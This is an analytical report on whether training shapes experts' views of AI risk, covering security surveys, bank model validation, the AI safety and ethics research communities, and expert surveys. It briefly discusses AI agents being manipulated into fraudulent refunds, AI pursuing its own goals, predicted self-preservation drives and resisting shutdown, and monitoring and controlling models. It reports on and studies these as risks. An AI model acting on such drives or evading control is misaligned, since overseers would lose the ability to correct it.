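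The same training can lead to the opposite conclusion. A company limits what its accountants can do with its bank accounts without first proving that any of them is dishonest. An engineer can likewise restrict an AI agent's access based on the damage it could do with the passwords it holds, without deciding whether it has goals. Distrust of untested claims applies equally to a company that says its model is nearly superhuman and one that says its model is safe. Several of IST's respondents complained that the government cannot independently check either kind of claim.

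How security practitioners frame a risk also depends on the context. IST's respondents thought of adversaries when they ranked threats to the country. When asked about AI tools in their own operations, ISC2's respondents worried most about mistakes and misplaced trust. The people who answered IST's nuclear questions had the same main worries. These answers suggest that security training does not teach people to see an adversary behind every risk.

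The account of adversarial reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, resting mainly on the nature of security work and on written comments from a sample with few security engineers. IST's data would allow a better test. If worry about misuse tends to go with doubt about AI acting on its own, respondents who ranked misuse in their top three should have given lower odds of losing control than other respondents did. If people who fear one AI harm tend to fear the others, as the toxicologists did with their 38 hazards, their odds should be similar or higher. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues haven't published this comparison, though IST has invited other researchers to analyze the data.

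### Estimating harm from AI-enabled hacking

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for getting numerical risk estimates from security specialists. It described a criminal group that tricks its way into a large American company and tries to plant malicious software there. The specialists estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the software, assuming it could use an AI model.

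The researchers defined how capable the model was using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They picked five, which took the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each one, the specialists assumed it was the hardest exercise the model could solve. They made a first estimate, read and discussed the others' estimates, and then gave a final one.

The researchers told everyone at the start that the group had a 25 percent chance of success without AI, a figure they took from professional forecasters. The specialists estimated that the models of early 2025 would raise this to 30 to 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40 to 65 percent. Murray and colleagues report that opinions diverged widely, even though everyone had the same scenario and starting figure, which probably brought the estimates closer together.

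The study was a small pilot. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers also excluded answers from two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each exercise, so such misunderstandings could easily happen. The estimate for "current" models is also out of date because it refers to systems such as OpenAI's o1.

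In a larger project from December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine specialists about every part of one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The specialists' answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than for probabilities. Their answers also varied more when the AI could solve harder exercises, so they disagreed most about the strongest systems.

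Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100 percent, so a 25 percent chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such ceiling. The expected yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success, and the damage per success. If two specialists agree on the chance of success, but one gives figures three times higher for each of the other three, their estimates of the total damage differ by a factor of 27. From a survey that asked only for the total, a reader couldn't tell that the two specialists agree about how good AI is at breaking in.

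## How do model risk managers and corporate risk officers judge AI risk?

Bank supervisors publish guidance on how model risk managers, the people who validate a bank's models, should judge a model. The guidance doesn't show what the managers think about the dangers of AI.

### The 2011 guidance

The founding document for model risk managers is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is known as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The OCC had issued narrower guidance on checking models in 2000.

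Under SR 11-7, a bank keeps an inventory of its models that records each model's purpose and any limits on its use. Validators, who generally did not build the model and have no stake in whether it passes, examine its design and compare its output with other models and with real outcomes. Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what later happened, over a period that the developers did not use to build it. The bank monitors each model while it is in use and reviews it at least once a year.

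The 2011 guidance also supported validators in refusing a model. It said that if they found significant flaws, the bank should forbid the model or allow it only under tight limits until the flaws were fixed. If the flaws were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The agencies recognized that a bank could have independent validators and still ignore them. They suggested that one sign of real influence was a pattern of validations that had led the bank to change a model or how it was used. They also wanted internal auditors to check the validators.

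The agencies already assumed that background affects judgment. They warned that decision makers and modelers "often come from quite different backgrounds" and may read the same report differently. They also thought that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. This resembles the bias that surveys found among industry toxicologists, but the agencies offered no data on model users.

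### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American supervisors have loosened these rules. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the two agencies supervise, with simpler steps for small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
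| Harm that counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, bad decisions and a damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with temporary exceptions | Usual, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Flaws too severe to fix | Reject the model | No instruction to reject it |

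The 2026 guidance still calls for effective challenge, and a bank can still reject any model. But a validator who wants to reject one can no longer cite a sentence in which supervisors tell the bank to do so. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The Federal Reserve notes that supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly.

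The 2026 guidance leaves out both generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions such as making payments. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving", told banks to rely on their general risk management for now, and planned to ask for information on how banks use them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. State bank regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

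The OCC partly filled the federal gap on November 4, when *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the OCC uses this term for everything previously called artificial intelligence, not specifically for AI that surpasses people at everything. It would cover a program that helps employees draft emails, for example.

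Under the framework, examiners can judge a system by what would happen if it failed and how much it does without a person, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

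British supervisors have not excluded generative AI from their guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) for banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) describes these principles as technology-agnostic and says the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) extended the principles' use by requiring these banks to assess how they manage their stress-test models against them from April 16, one day before American regulators replaced SR 11-7. In October, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, added examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*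 (2026).

### Validating a loan model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The inventory entry is easy to write because the model has one purpose and produces one number. Validators can check whether the developers used data from similar borrowers, and whether a small change in someone's income causes an unreasonably large change in the estimate.

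They can then back-test it. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between 173 and 227. But defaults cluster, because a recession or a factory closure affects many borrowers at once, so a sensible validator allows a wider range. Still, if 290 people default in an ordinary year, the model probably underestimates the risk. The bank can recalibrate it, stop using it for borrowers whose risk it predicts poorly, or reject it.

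The validators can spot early signs of trouble from missed payments in the first few months, without waiting a full year. They can also check how often loan officers overrule the model. If the officers' decisions consistently turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

Even this test can miss wrongful rejections, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of good applicants could pass every comparison with known defaults, although an ethicist might ask about those applicants first.

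### Validating a general-purpose assistant

Suppose the bank buys an AI assistant. Employees use it to summarize contracts and draft letters to customers, and it can issue refunds.

The first difficulty is recording an AI assistant in the bank's model inventory. SR 11-7 defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, so an assistant that writes letters might not have counted as one even in 2011, though the agencies did want rigorous controls on tools outside the definition. The bank can list the uses it has approved, but employees may think of others. Under the OCC's new framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, a bank may also record what an assistant is not designed to do, which data it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it.

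Examining the design is also harder, because the company that built the assistant may keep the details secret. For products like this, the 2011 guidance suggests relying more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the input slightly and seeing how the output changes. A validator could ask the same question ten ways and check whether the answer stays the same.

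Validators can still test some of the assistant's work in the ordinary way. For example, they can check the contract end dates in a thousand summaries against the original contracts. Letters to customers are harder to test because they have no single correct version, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a letter is misleading. The bank may learn that it misled a customer only when a complaint arrives months later.

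Validation against known outcomes stops working for rare and serious failures, such as a refund to a fraudster who has talked the assistant into paying. Suppose validators run 3,000 realistic tests and see no such failure. They can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An assistant that handles 50,000 tasks a day could therefore pass every test and still fail up to about 50 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, validators would need about three million tests without a failure.

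Those figures also overstate how much the tests show, because they hold only if real use resembles the tests. Fraudsters look for requests that nobody tested. The developer may also update the assistant a week later, and the old results would then be for a different product.

One remedy is a "human in the loop", a person who approves each output before the bank acts on it. At one minute per task, checking 50,000 tasks a day would take more than 100 full-time employees, and they might soon start approving everything. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. A bank could instead require human approval only for actions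 that are expensive or hard to undo.

The bank can also limit the damage without knowing how often the assistant fails. If it caps refunds at $100 each and $5,000 a day in total, and the assistant can't change the caps, it knows the most it can lose through refunds. SR 11-7 similarly recommended that banks with too little data to validate a model tell senior managers about the gap and compensate with other controls.

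This works because the bank decides what the assistant can reach. It works much less well for a developer about to release a model that might help someone design a pathogen. The harm would happen outside the company, with no daily limit, and the developer might have no clear outcome to compare with a forecast until a disaster happened.

### What risk officers have told supervisors

In October 2025, the PRA (2025) met chief risk officers from 21 firms to discuss applying its model risk principles to AI. According to the Bank of England, the PRA's presentation covered risk appetite, explainability, overfitting, independent validation and monitoring, among other topics. These topics concern whether a bank can trust its own models. The supervisors chose them, so the agenda is weak evidence of what the risk officers worry about most.

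In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI adoption with banks and insurers. Most participants did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules, although they thought risk management would have to evolve as firms adopted more complex systems. They may have seen no need for such rules because they were relaxed about AI, because they trusted the existing rules, or because they did not want new ones, which their companies would have to follow. The Bank's summary does not identify the participants' professions.

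Supervisors' concern seems to have grown since then. In October 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

Neither the guidance nor the Bank's account of these meetings includes a risk officer's estimate of when AGI will arrive or how likely an AI catastrophe is. Inferring these estimates from risk officers' training would be circular, because it would assume that training predicts them, which is disputed.

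### Does the training hide harms without precedent?

There is a reasonable case that someone who spends twenty years in model risk management might come to treat a danger with no loss data as no danger at all. Back-testing encourages model risk managers to focus on events that happen often enough to count. Supervisors also define model risk by its consequences for the bank, and in 2026 they narrowed the definition to financial consequences. Under that definition, a harm that falls entirely on people outside the bank would matter only if it led to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

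But the guidance repeatedly warns against that mistake. In 2011 the agencies asked banks to test models in conditions outside the range of ordinary expectations. They warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, and that picking an extreme value from a model's forecasts is not necessarily cautious, because the model may have the whole distribution wrong. A validator who took this seriously would not be reassured by the fact that AI has never caused a catastrophe.

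In the 2011 guidance, regulators also asked banks to consider whether models that share data or assumptions could fail together. A similar concern now applies to AI across the financial system. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum of public and private members, is studying many firms' dependence on a few AI providers and whether AI could speed up contagion in financial markets. The Bank also plans to work with the UK's AI Security Institute on threats to financial stability from advanced AI agents. People in finance are studying these dangers even though none has a long record of past losses.

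These examples suggest that financial risk management can deal with unprecedented harm. They aren't conclusive evidence of how individual validators think, because people can know a rule and still neglect it, and supervisors may be more alert to such dangers than bank employees are. The harms are also mostly financial, and a person could be very good at imagining a market collapse caused by AI without ever having considered a loss of human control.

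### Can a validator stop an AI model?

The case for model risk managers rests more on their authority to restrict a model than on the problems they notice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all delayed releases, but in each case the company that would profit from the model also decided whether it was safe enough. SR 11-7 was meant to separate those roles within a bank. It gave people with no stake in a model the authority to restrict it, and it encouraged banks to tie validators' pay to the quality of their criticism.

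Some people in banking think this experience carries over to AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework partly supports this, since it builds on existing controls and does not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

A validator's power to refuse a model comes from the job rather than from training. A validator who moved to an AI company would bring a habit of asking for evidence, but could not delay a release unless the company granted that authority. Even in banks, much of that authority depends on senior managers and on supervisors who can act if the bank ignores a serious problem. When the agencies dropped the instruction to reject badly flawed models, validators had less official support for using their skills, even though the skills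 themselves had not changed.

Independence is also of limited use without technical knowledge. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose AI. A validator who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one may approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one based on whether the paperwork is complete.

A bank's validators control only what the bank uses. If they reject an AI assistant, they protect the bank and its customers, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else. To stop the model itself, someone would need the same independence and authority inside the developer, or legal power over it from outside.

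## Do people trained in ethics and people working on AI safety fear different things?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly study different harms and seldom write papers together. This is weaker evidence about the effect of training than it seems, because both communities include philosophers and computer scientists. The main studies comparing the two also group people by their papers or conferences, not by what they studied at university.

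### How the AI safety community formed

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where its members develop and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

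They found that effective altruism and the study of existential risk had drawn several overlapping groups together. These groups also shared longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Money helped these ideas spread. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to such causes through the FTX Future Fund, and many of its grants strengthened the community. The fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept thriving, with members in technology companies, universities and policy organizations.

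Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary recruit, a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, all without taking an ethics course. The community turns the student's general moral concern into a specific fear. This is an illustration and doesn't show how many people follow that path.

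LessWrong is one of these forums. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how its members discuss AI risk, 56.5 percent of them work in computing and 63.9 percent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A consequentialist who thinks extinction is even slightly likely has a reason to worry about it most, whatever they studied. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, which probably improves discussion but could also discourage people who disagree with the forum's usual views.

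The study by Ahmed and colleagues doesn't examine the AI ethics community in depth, so it can't show whether the safety community is unusually close-knit. Another limitation is that it appeared in a special issue with a critical outlook. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

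People who work on AI safety accept some of the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about the future of AI and their community's mistakes. The mistakes they named included insularity and a lack of independent thought. Their most common fear was of an AI system taking over, but others worried about inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human power. The interviewer had asked them not to defer to other people's opinions, which may have brought out disagreements they would normally keep quiet about.

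Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers' separation from universities as a trade-off in which they escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths. When a user posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, the few replies were about how hard the text was to read.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between safety and ethics research. From 102,329 papers presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified papers that matched only one field's keywords as pure safety or pure ethics, and 609 papers (9.5 percent) matched both. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with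 only one paper in the collection.

In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links were between people in the same camp. The figure would have been about half if people had picked their co-authors at random from two camps of similar size. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5 percent were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps lowers each camp's percentage but counts only once in the total.

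The method partly guarantees a high figure, because a coauthored paper's keywords count toward each author's score. If Ana has written only pure safety papers and Ben only pure ethics papers, they can't have written one together, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Every link between the camps must therefore involve someone whose work is mixed. Such people make up 51 percent of the network, and the percentages add up only if Roytburg and Miller assigned each of them to one side.

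Roytburg and Miller did compare their result with networks whose labels or links they had shuffled at random. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the comparison doesn't correct for it. A fairer test would classify each pair of co-authors by the papers they did not write together. The camps would probably still look separate, but perhaps less so.

Safety and ethics researchers are connected mainly through the people with the most co-authors. The top 1 percent, about 46 people, are on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile. However, the same people were on 52.9 percent of the chains when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, so the network depends on a few prolific authors whether or not there are two distinct groups. The study doesn't report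 what those authors were trained in.

Its definition of safety is also very broad. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the papers under narrower definitions. It kept 81.1 percent of the ethics papers under ethics, but only 27.3 percent of the safety papers under safety. Most of the other safety papers were about reliability, such as making a model robust to unusual data, or about machine learning in general. Much of the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be between ethics researchers and engineers who rarely think about catastrophe.

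### What each community studies

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, which includes image classifiers that fail when a picture is slightly corrupted. The least common was undesirable behavior by AI systems, which included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that safety research is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that presenting it as a campaign against extinction may drive away people who could contribute. Their result fits the UCL survey, in which only about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry.

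Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search method made their result almost inevitable. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in many engineers who may not consider themselves part of an AI safety community. They left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and their search ended in November 2023. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community held together by shared beliefs, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied a research topic. Both are called AI safety, but many people are involved in only one of them.

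Philosophers also disagree about how to define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm caused by AI. A study of biased hiring software would then be safety research. They point out that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

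*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from the earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories.

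Ethics papers were most often about discrimination and exclusion. Almost no safety papers dealt with software that manages workers, data collected without consent, or automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Almost no ethics papers dealt with AI that improves itself, AI agents that collude, or models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. The two groups studied some of the same topics but asked different questions about them.

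| Shared topic | Typical question in ethics papers | Typical question in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model | Can the people affected understand its decision and act on it? | Can researchers monitor and control it? |
| Testing | Are its results fair? | Is it robust, and could someone misuse it? |
| Governance | Who is liable when it causes harm? | Does it stay reliable throughout its use? |
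| Data that changes over time | Does it remain fair? | Does it remain accurate? |

The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Safety researchers could be taking up social questions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the change could also come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike.

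Researchers' papers are an imperfect guide to their fears. A researcher may study bias in loan decisions because good data exist, but privately worry more about war. Another may work on robustness because a company pays for it. Finding out what researchers fear requires asking them.

### Both kinds of harm on one scale

In a Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI risk specialists about 24 categories of risk, which an earlier project had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. The categories include typical concerns of AI ethics, such as unfair discrimination and loss of privacy, and of AI safety, such as AI pursuing its own goals. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

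The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses and also includes oppression on a global scale. "Apartheid-like conditions" are one level lower.

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies take no new measures.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Experts in this area |
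|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order means little. Adding the percentages together would also be wrong, because one disaster could count under several risks.

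Power centralization ranks beside weapons and dangerous capabilities, but it isn't clearly an ethics concern or a safety concern. The study defines it as AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands and increasing inequality. An ethics researcher might think of a few companies controlling everyone's access to work and information, while a safety researcher might think of a coup carried out with AI, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list among the topics of safety papers.

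The experts also considered a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. They still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Their estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent. These estimates seem to contradict the common assumption that ethics researchers study real but modest harms while safety researchers study unlikely but enormous ones.

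But the design makes such comparisons unreliable, because experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, and on average they gave it a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if pragmatic measures were taken. If the other 238 would have given it 4 percent, the average for the whole panel would have been 5 percent, and environmental harm would have ranked at or near the bottom of the list. The specialists' estimate could reflect either their knowledge or worry they had before they specialized.

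Specialists don't always give their own subject the highest rating. One participant, who mentioned doing research on both fairness and safety, assigned 70 percent to "substantial" harm from discrimination and 30 percent to "severe" harm, leaving nothing for catastrophe. The panel also doesn't divide neatly into ethics and safety specialists. Participants claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average, so many must have rated both kinds of harm.

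Everyone could answer the question about top concerns, so it avoids the problem. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and AI-driven disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1 percent). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. The high severity score for power centralization therefore doesn't seem to come only from the people who rated it. Still, about three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the most common concern.

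Neither the paper nor its supplement breaks these answers down by expertise. The supplement gives participants' regions, employers, gender and areas of expertise, but not their degrees. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the data link each person's expertise to their top concerns, another researcher could compare specialties, though not training, by checking whether the 100 experts on discrimination chose AI pursuing its own goals less often than the other participants.

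### Does attention to one kind of harm crowd out the other?

The ethics side argues that money, talent and political attention are limited, and that the people AI harms today are often those with the least power to demand help. If governments concentrate on a disaster that may never happen, these people have to wait for justice. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, add that speculation about existential risk harms efforts to regulate the damage AI already does. They want less attention on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how society uses AI now, because any future with AI will develop from its present use.

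Some evidence suggests that attention and money have shifted. The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly one donor can expand a field, but it isn't evidence that AI ethics lost anything, because Bankman-Fried was already committed to effective altruism and might otherwise have funded one of that movement's other causes. Roytburg and Miller say that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, citing the International AI Safety Report of 2025. But Saeri and colleagues describe the same series of reports as covering threats from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control.

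The safety side's best argument is that the same research often helps with both groups' concerns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that most research relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics. For instance, a method for finding why a model deceives its users might also reveal why it rejects qualified job applicants. The overlap in what the two communities study makes this argument plausible, but a tool designed to help researchers control a model won't necessarily help an applicant appeal a decision.

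Because attention is limited, a focus on present harms can also distract from long-term catastrophic risks. Roytburg and Miller note that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't address them. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction could reasonably call the focus on present harms the more dangerous distraction, because nobody could compensate the victims of extinction or correct the mistake afterward.

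Publication counts give no sign that either field has kept the other from growing. Roytburg and Miller found 510 papers on safety or ethics in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, with nearly equal numbers on each subject over the whole period. But either field might have grown faster without the other, and publication counts don't measure influence on governments.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about budgets and laws, since a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a small agency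 can investigate both.

One field is most likely to crowd out the other where something is fixed, such as the agenda of a summit or the staff of a regulator. This is less likely in research that serves both purposes, or where a donor would never have funded the other field. The experts in the Delphi study expected pragmatic measures to reduce all 24 risks, but nobody asked them to divide a limited budget, which is what the dispute is about. A better test would be to record how many discrimination cases a regulator handled before and after it took on catastrophic risks, and whether its staff grew.

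### Philosophers and engineers on both sides

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Yet Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, trained as an electrical engineer. She has accused effective altruism of promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. Computing societies run both conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to define AI ethics, so many of the ethics researchers they counted are probably computer scientists.

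Moral philosophy can also support either set of priorities. A philosopher who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today may put extinction first even if it is unlikely, while one who thinks justice means first helping those whom institutions already treat unfairly may put discrimination first. The two could disagree in this way even if they had the same degree and gave the same probability of catastrophe.

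These examples show that people trained in ethics can take either side, but not what ethicists believe on average. LEAP has no group for ethicists, and the AI Impacts survey didn't draw on the main AI ethics conferences. A useful survey would ask moral philosophers inside and outside AI research how likely they think a defined catastrophe is, which harm they would address first, and how much weight they give to future people. The answers could show whether those who disagree about priorities also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is.

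## Does training produce the view, or does the view decide the training?

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 computer science students worry that AI will cause a catastrophe. Thirty percent of the worried students and 2 percent of the others go into AI safety research. The field gains 76 people, of whom 60, or 79 percent, are worried. Of the 924 students who chose other careers, 15 percent are worried. A survey would find a 64-point gap between the two groups, even though training had not changed anyone's mind.

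Training could also produce a field in which 79 percent of researchers are worried. If the 76 had been a random sample of the students, about 15 of them would have been worried at the start. If their training then persuaded 45 of the other 61, the field would again have 60 worried researchers out of 76. About 20 percent of the students in other careers would be worried, so the gap would be nearly as large as before.

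The survey can add more selection, because worried researchers may be more likely to reply. Suppose 79 percent of a field is worried. If 20 percent of the worried researchers answer a questionnaire and only 10 percent of the others do, 88 percent of the respondents will be worried.

Nearly all surveys of AI experts question people once, after they have chosen a career, so the results can't show whether training shaped their views or their views shaped their choice of training. Some better evidence comes from studies that measured what people knew about AI safety or tried to change their minds.

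### Do people worry less because they know less?

Field invited 1,090 people to take a survey, and 111 responded. Most of those invited were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. Seventy-eight percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

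Many respondents didn't know the theory behind the worry. One of the concepts Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will pursue the same sub-goals. For example, an AI system told to cure a disease and another told to maximize advertising revenue would both achieve more with extra money and computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.)

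Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, think the risks are overstated and expect to be able to turn off a system that misbehaves. People in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives. These are each occupation's average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
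|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

"Clusters" may be too strong a word. Field found that certain answers tend to go together, but the same correlations would appear if people ranged smoothly from relaxed to worried instead of forming two separate camps.

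The people who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching the concepts should make people more concerned.

The evidence that training produces the view is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one explains about 5 percent of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers may account for most of that correlation. Their averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people. If those seven rated their knowledge of the concept two points higher on a five-point scale than everyone else did, and knowledge were unrelated to concern among the rest, the correlation would still be about −0.17 by a rough calculation. Most of Field's result could therefore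 come from people who chose to work on AI safety, perhaps because they were already worried.

The link was stronger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Only 15 percent of those who knew this concept thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Even if all seven safety researchers knew the concept and none agreed that we can always turn AI off, the figure among the remaining people who knew it would be only about 21 percent. This hints that knowledge matters, but it comes from around 19 people, and someone who is already worried has more reason to read about oversight.

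The same reasoning works in the other direction. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A skeptic could argue, with about equally good evidence, that safety researchers would worry less if they took more machine learning courses.

People can also accept the conclusion of instrumental convergence without knowing the concept. Fifty-one percent of respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, although only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. The three occupations in the table barely differ on whether these drives will emerge, but they disagree far more about whether people could switch such a system off.

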